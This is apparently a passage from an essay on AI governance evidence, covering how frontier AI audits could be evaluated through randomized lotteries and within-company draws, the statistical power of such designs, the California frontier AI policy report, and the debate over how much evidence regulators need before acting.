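In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims and practices. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the security of models and user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also cover how a company makes safety decisions and uses unreleased models.

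The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the next level, the auditor sees more confidential information and looks at the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

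Audits of this kind could be well suited to a lottery. Brundage and colleagues list the shortage of qualified auditors as one of the main obstacles, much as OSHA lacked enough inspectors. If auditors can examine only half of the eligible products at the second level this year, choosing that half at random is both fair and informative. All the companies could still receive the basic audit.

Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after major releases and serious incidents. These reviews are sensible for safety, but they are misleading as evidence for the same reason as inspections that follow an accident. A researcher should exclude them from the comparison or count them separately from the randomly chosen audits.

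A company-wide audit needs a different design, in which a random draw decides when each company's audit starts. Five of the nine companies might start in January and the other four a year later. Every company eventually gets an audit, and for one year the later group serves as a comparison for the earlier one. The draw would make all 126 possible sets of five equally likely, so the permutation test's p-value would be exact.

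Comparing each company's change over the year also makes the study more sensitive. If companies' scores a year apart have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the changes is only 0.45 times that of the scores. The smallest effect the study could reliably detect then falls from 2.2 standard deviations of the companies' scores to about 1.0, which is still large. The later companies may also start preparing as soon as they learn their date.

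All of this requires a common definition of an incident that stays fixed for the whole study. A regulator could, for example, require every developer to report each case in which a model took an action that its user had forbidden and that cost more than a set amount to reverse. People who don't know which products the auditors have examined should collect the results, since an audit will uncover problems that would otherwise go unrecorded.

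Researchers should also publish their analysis plan before they see the results, as the federal inspection study did. Without a published plan, its researchers could probably have searched several kinds of injury and time periods for a combination with a p-value below 0.05 instead of 0.07.

Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors to the workplaces where visits were expected to help most, instead of choosing workplaces by lottery. For AI, it would be reckless to let chance decide whether a model with dangerous biological capabilities is audited. A regulator could audit the most dangerous systems every time and choose randomly among the rest, though the results would then apply only to the rest.

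### Nine companies with six products each

Suppose each of the nine companies has six products, for a total of 54. Within each company, a random draw selects three products for a thorough audit now, and the other three are audited a year later. Six months after the draw, an outside team attacks all 54 products in the same way and records how often each one's safeguards fail.

The number of possible draws is no longer a problem. There are 20 ways to choose three of six products at one company, and 20⁹, or about 512 billion, across all nine companies.

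If products from one company have a correlation of ρ and s is the standard deviation among all the products, the smallest effect that this comparison within companies can detect with 80% power is roughly

2.8 × s × √(2(1 − ρ) / 27)

where 27 is the number of audited products. With ρ = 0.5 this gives 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.55 after allowing for the need to estimate s. If the safeguards fail in 30% of attacks on average and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the study could detect a fall to about 24.5%.

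The table compares this with randomly choosing companies, where auditors examine every product at five companies and none at the other four. It lists the smallest detectable effect, measured in standard deviations across products.

| Design | Six products per company | Twelve products per company |
|---|---|---|
| Draw among companies | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Draw within each company | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Draw within each company, half the benefit spreads | 1.1 | 0.77 |

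The last row accounts for spillover between products, since engineers who learn of a flaw in the chatbot may well fix it in the coding tool too. If half of an audit's benefit reaches the unaudited products, the measured difference is half the true effect.

Auditors could limit this by choosing products with separate models and staff, but they can hardly ask a company to leave a known flaw unfixed. Combining the two draws would be a better check. If companies that start audits early improve across all their products, while their audited products do no better than the rest, the benefit has probably spread.

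Companies that know an auditor might come may prepare all their products, including those nobody examines, and neither draw would show this effect. Levine made the same point about the Californian study, which couldn't measure how the threat of an inspection affected other workplaces. To measure the effect of expecting an audit, a researcher would need data from before the audits were announced.

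### Historical cases in the California report

California's policymakers couldn't wait for a trial like this before developing an approach to governing AI. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics to help. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain that fields with stronger scientific foundations, such as medicine, often prioritize randomized trials. They considered the science of AI too immature for that and drew on a wider range of evidence, including simulations, tests of current models and historical cases.

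The report uses the early internet to argue that initial design choices can constrain a technology for decades, so governments should assess risks early. It concludes from examples in consumer products and energy that regulators should use industry's expertise but have independent ways to check its safety claims. These lessons support its recommendations for transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harms after release.

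Historical cases can show that something is possible and how it happens. If companies in several industries knew about a danger and kept quiet, a regulator has good reason not to rely on AI companies' word alone. But the cases can't show how often companies behave this way, because people remember the scandals better than the firms that told the truth. The report also includes some examples of successful policy, which helps a little, but these were still chosen with their outcomes known.

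History also cannot provide the size of an effect. The Californian inspections reduced injuries by about 9%, a figure a legislator can compare with the cost of the inspections. The internet's history provides no similar figure for AI audits. Bommasani and colleagues seem aware of this limit, since they recommend policies that would generate better evidence for later decisions.

### How much evidence to wait for

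Researchers disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and that governments should help produce it. They recommend, for example, that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

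There is a good case for this approach. A rule based on a guess can force every company to adopt the same useless practice, leaving researchers no companies without it for comparison. Such a rule can also reassure the public without making anyone safer, and the officials and firms that come to depend on it will resist its repeal. Hausman's results illustrate the risk of relying on guesses. The data didn't support the claim that profit-seeking owners would make reactors less safe, which many people had found obvious.

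Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about the delay. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research as a way to avoid regulation. AI companies control much of the information about their own systems, so if a government requires strong evidence before acting, the companies can influence when it acts. A high standard of proof also makes regulators more likely to address harms that are familiar and easy to measure than harms that have never happened. For example, it would have been a terrible mistake for nuclear regulators to wait until there had been enough meltdowns for statistical analysis.

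The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since Casper and colleagues also think that the first aim of regulation should be to help people find and study the risks. Disclosure rules and access for outside researchers impose little burden and are easy to reverse, so both arguments support them. The two sides disagree mainly about burdensome requirements whose benefits nobody has measured, such as withholding a model until its developer can show that it is safe.

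When only a handful of companies can be compared, finding no significant effect can be weak evidence that a policy doesn't work. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that audits have a large effect, of 0.8 standard deviations, and an 80% chance that they do nothing. A comparison of five audited companies with four others would miss the large effect about 82% of the time. If audits do nothing, it would find no significant effect 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a study that finds no significant effect should lower the regulator's probability that audits work only from 20% to about 18%.

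A study using the draw among 54 products would miss an effect of 0.55 standard deviations only 20% of the time. If the regulator started with a 20% chance of an effect that size, finding nothing would lower that chance to 5%, provided the benefits hadn't spread to the unaudited products. Suppose audits cost $100 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of harm a year if they worked. Requiring them is worthwhile if the chance that they work is above 10%. The regulator should therefore stop requiring audits after finding nothing in the draw among products, but keep requiring them after finding nothing in the comparison of companies.
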